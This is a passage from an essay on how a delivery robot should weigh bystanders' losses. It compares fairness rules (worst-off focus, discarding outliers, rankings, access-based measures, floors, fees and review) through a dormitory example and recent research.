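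Any rule that looks beyond the average also needs more information. Ge and colleagues prove that asking each person to compare one pair of options is enough to find the option with the highest average welfare, but not to learn how widely people's welfare varies. Two comparisons per person are enough for that, as is a single one in which people can also say whether their preference is strong. But their model assumes that everyone's preferences have the same overall strength, so it can't represent someone who is more sensitive overall than her neighbors.

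### Discarding the largest loss

The robot could ignore the largest loss, since it may be an error or a lie. Route A would then score 1 and route B would score 4, so the robot would take A whether Dana loses 8 points or 800. She would be protected only if a second student was equally fragile, or claimed to be. A student who lied alone would gain nothing, but two who lied together would get route B, because the robot would discard only one of their claims.

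Zhai and colleagues tried something similar in machine learning. They first trained a classifier on 5,049 records from COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Methods that concentrate on the worst-served cases performed badly, and their accuracy fluctuated during training. After the researchers removed the 1,000 records that an ordinary model fitted worst, those methods became accurate and stable. Giving 20% of the remaining records false labels made the methods unstable again but hardly affected ordinary training. The method proposed in DORO therefore discards a small share of the largest losses at each step and then concentrates on the worst of the rest.

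This is good evidence that a worst-off rule can focus on bad data, which would also be a danger for a robot that has to estimate bystanders' losses. But the experiment can't distinguish wrong records from people the model serves badly. *Contextures* (2025) acknowledges that the removed records "are not 100% outliers". Zhai and colleagues also require the discarded share to be at least as large as the true share of bad data. In the dormitory, the designer would have to guess how many students are lying, then ignore that many of the people who seem to suffer most.

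### Rankings instead of amounts

The robot could avoid comparing intensities by asking each person only how she ranks its policies, as in *Policy Aggregation*. But every bystander would like the robot to stay in the kitchen, so a vote among bystanders would always keep it there. The designer has to remove that option or give a vote to the student who ordered dinner.

Suppose the robot must deliver and can choose any share of evenings for route A. Dana wants that share to be as low as possible and the nine want it as high as possible. The paper adapts several voting rules to such choices, and they give quite different answers:

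- Quantile fairness looks at the proportion of all possible policies that each person likes less than the chosen one, and makes the lowest such proportion as high as possible. The robot uses each route on half the evenings, so Dana loses 5.5 points on average and the others lose 2.5.
- The proportional veto core lets any 10% of the people veto 10% of the policies, any 20% veto 20%, and so on. The robot takes A on nine evenings in ten.
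- Borda count adds up everyone's proportions. The robot always takes A.

Nobody gains by exaggerating a loss under these rules, because a larger loss doesn't change which route a person prefers. Ivy has no reason to set up her dominoes either. Under quantile fairness, she would get route B on half the evenings without them, and on the other evenings the trolley would knock them over.

But quantile fairness also gives Kit half the evenings over a difference of 0.1 points, even if 99 people prefer the other route. The veto rule's result depends on how many people prefer each route, so in the larger building it would give Dana one evening in a hundred, however ill she was.

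If the student who ordered dinner has a vote and the robot is allowed to stay in the kitchen, a theorem in the paper limits how often the robot can stay there. When the robot can mix three actions, there is always a policy that everyone prefers to at least 4/9 of the alternatives. Under quantile fairness, the student would therefore get dinner on at least two evenings in three.

Alamdari and colleagues tested these rules in a simulation where an agent could inspect only one of five warehouses at a time. Each person cared about certain warehouses, and the researchers varied the size of people's penalties. This comes closer than the earlier experiments to testing an exaggerated scale against a worst-off rule, although the people's values were the agent's whole objective, not a side-effect penalty.

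The researchers used the Gini index, where 0 means perfect equality, to measure inequality among five people who each cared about one warehouse. The index was 0.44 when the agent maximized the sum, 0.29 when it favored the worst-off, and 0.02 under quantile fairness. They first rescaled everyone's results to the same range, so the comparison assumes that differences in scale don't matter. If one person really would have suffered more from an incident, a rule that gave her extra protection would have looked unfair by this measure.

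The paper conjectures that no reasonable rule of this kind is fully strategyproof. It adds that manipulation would be difficult if the agent learned people's values from their behavior, because a person would have to act so that the agent inferred a false ranking that helped them. This difficulty seems plausible in a system with hundreds of states, but less so in a corridor where a student only has to walk out when the trolley comes.

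### Measuring resources or access

A designer can still have the robot compare people, but on a different measure. In *A Theory of Fairness and Social Welfare* (2011), the economists Marc Fleurbaey and François Maniquet compare people's resources, valued by each person's own preferences, instead of their satisfaction. In the dormitory, the robot could ask how many minutes of free time each student would give up to avoid a disturbance. Suppose Dana would give up 80 minutes to avoid route A and 30 to avoid route B, while each of the others would give up 10 to avoid A and 40 to avoid B. The robot then takes B, as before.

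This measure puts everyone's losses on the same scale and still counts real fragility. A student who calls her loss 800 points gains nothing if she would still give up only 20 minutes, and nobody can give up more minutes than the evening has. But a student who has taught herself to love silence might also give up 80 minutes, so the measure doesn't distinguish a cultivated taste from an illness. People can also lie about how many minutes they would give up, unless they actually have to give them up.

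Access is a simpler measure, because it covers only what people are still able to do. Alamdari and colleagues proposed a version for considerate agents that counts the tasks other people could still start in the state the agent leaves behind. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, go further. They score each person's ability to reach each possible goal from 0 to 1, partly to keep "utility monsters" with unlimited utility from dominating. If a person can reliably reach n goals, her power is log₂ n. The AI system then tries to keep the sum of 1/n^ξ over all the people low, where a higher ξ gives more protection to people with few options. (The full formula also covers uncertain goals and later times.)

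Suppose each student normally has four things she can do in an evening. Route A leaves the nine with all four, but a migraine leaves Dana with one. Route B leaves the nine with two, while Dana is uncomfortable but keeps all four. With ξ = 2, the sum is 1.56 on A and 2.31 on B, so the robot takes A. At ξ = 3 the routes tie, and above 3 the robot takes B.

Even a high ξ does not give the worst-off person absolute priority. Heitzig and Potham prove that if someone drops from two options to one, the loss outweighs any gain for up to 2^ξ − 1 other people who also have two options. With ξ = 3, a large enough gain for at least eight such people can make up for the loss.

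This approach would protect the good-humored student whose wheelchair ramp the trolley blocks, since losing access counts even if he hardly minds. It would not protect Dana if she could work through the pain. Claims about how strongly someone feels have no effect, because the system doesn't try to infer people's actual goals. But people could still give up options on purpose. With ξ = 3, going from two options to one adds about 40 times as much to the sum as going from four to three, so someone who had made herself dependent on her room would have much more influence over the robot, though she would also have to live with fewer options every day. Heitzig and Potham have supported their proposal with proofs and small theoretical cases, and have left experiments for later.

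### Ordinary sensitivity with exceptions for health

The robot could instead count the loss that a person of ordinary sensitivity would suffer, as courts do when deciding whether noise is a nuisance. Everyone then loses 1 point on A and 4 on B, so A is worth 8 and B is worth 2, and the robot takes A. The student who loves silence and the owner of the dominoes lose their influence, and so does Dana, unless the designer makes an exception for health.

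With the exception, her 8 points count again and the robot takes B. But the exception brings back every problem of the original penalty when a medical condition is involved. Two students whose illnesses rule out opposite routes can still unintentionally stop the robot from acting, and people who exaggerate have a reason to describe a dislike as an illness.

A two-step version would keep the robot from freezing. The robot would choose its route by counting health losses in full, then decide whether to deliver at all by counting ordinary losses. For Dana, it would choose B in the first step and deliver in the second, because B is worth 10 − 8 = 2. One of the judges in the falcon case set a similar limit on the landowner's duty. But if Dana were six times as sensitive, she would lose 18 points on B and the robot would still deliver, so dangers to life would need a stronger exception that could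 stop the delivery.

### A floor of basic protections

Such an exception is in effect a floor. The robot rules out any action that violates a short list of protections, such as keeping lethal allergens away from people and exits clear. For each remaining action, it subtracts a tenth of the total loss. If neither route violates a protection, A is worth 8.3 and B is worth 6.1, so the robot takes A. If the list also includes not causing migraines, the robot rules out A and takes B.

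This is close to the guaranteed minimum that most groups chose in Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiments. But their floor was an amount of money, and a floor in welfare points would let one person capture the penalty again. If nobody may lose more than 10 points, someone with more than 1.25 times Dana's sensitivity can rule out A, and someone with more than about 3.3 times her sensitivity can rule out both routes. A list of specific harms avoids this dependence on scale, but it gives people a strong reason to claim that they would suffer a listed harm. People whose suffering falls just outside the list get very little protection, because the robot only adds their losses to everyone else's.

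A floor can also be based on how each person ranks the policies. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia prove that in any environment, there is a policy that each person prefers to at least 1/e, or about 37%, of the alternatives. The designer could guarantee everyone this floor and then minimize the total loss. Under this rule, a robot that had to deliver would take A on about 63% of evenings, and Dana would lose about 6.2 points on average.

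### Evidence, fees and human review

All these formulas use the losses as reported. A designer could instead leave the worst-off penalty unchanged and make extreme claims harder to submit. Suppose any claimed loss above 4 points counts as 4 until someone checks it. Routes A and B then tie, and a robot that breaks ties by choosing the lower total loss takes A. If the check takes a week and the robot delivers every evening, Dana loses 35 points more than she would have on B.

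If the robot protects people first and checks later, she is safe, but the other nine students together lose 189 more points in the same week if Fay makes a false claim. Protecting first lowers the largest loss from 8 to 4 when a claim is genuine, but raises it from 2 to 4 when the claim is Fay's false one. To keep the largest loss low on average, the designer should therefore protect first if more than a third of such claims are genuine.

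Fees can deter people who have little to gain. If one point is worth $1 to everyone, a fee of $2.50 for each rerouted delivery would deter Fay, who saves only 1.25 points, and Ivy, who saves 2. Dana saves 5, so she would pay. The fee has to recur, because Fay's savings would exceed a single payment of $2.50 by the third delivery. Dana would also be paying because she is ill, and the fee would work badly if the schemer was rich and the fragile person poor. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments often impractical, which is one reason they looked for a method without them, based on the median.

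Requiring evidence stops people from exaggerating but not from making themselves vulnerable, since an inspector would find real dominoes on Ivy's floor. A human reviewer can ask why the dominoes are there, and can also find solutions outside the robot's options. For example, Dana could move to a quiet vacant room away from the corridor, if the building has one. Route A would then take 1 point from each of the nine students and nothing from Dana, and the delivery would be worth 8. But review takes time, and too many requests at once can leave a robot waiting, as happened to Waymo's cars.

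### The repairs side by side

The table shows what each kind of bystander can get from the robot in the ten-student building. The student with the expensive taste has taught herself to love silence and has the same losses as Dana. Fay can claim any losses she likes, and Ivy can arrange any real loss on route A.

| Repair | Fragile (Dana) | Expensive taste | Exaggerator (Fay) | Created vulnerability (Ivy) |
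|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Route B | Route B | Route B, or stops the robot | Route B |
| Cap at 4.5 | Route B | Route B | Route B, but can't stop the robot | Route B |
| Rescaling, with alternation | B on 6 evenings in 11 | Same as Dana | Gains only by changing the proportions | Gains nothing from the dominoes |
| Average of the three largest | Route A | Route A | B, if she claims over 1.25 times Dana's losses | B, with a loss above 10 |
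| Power mean, p = 2 | Route A | Route A | B, if she claims about 1.6 times Dana's losses | B, with a loss above 11.6 |
| Discarding the largest | Route A | Route A | Needs an accomplice | Needs an accomplice |
| Rankings, quantile fairness | B on half the evenings | Same as Dana | Gains nothing by exaggerating | Gains nothing from the dominoes |
| Access, with a high ξ | B, if the noise stops her activities | A, if she can still do everything | Has to fake an inability | Has to give up real options |
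| Ordinary sensitivity, health exception | Route B | Route A | B, with a false medical claim | A, unless the loss is medical |
| Floor, then sum | B, if the floor covers migraines | Route A | B, with a false claim to a listed harm | A, unless the harm is on the list |
| Evidence, fee or review | B, perhaps after a delay | Depends on the reviewer | A, if someone can test the claim | Passes inspection, but a fee or a reviewer may stop her |
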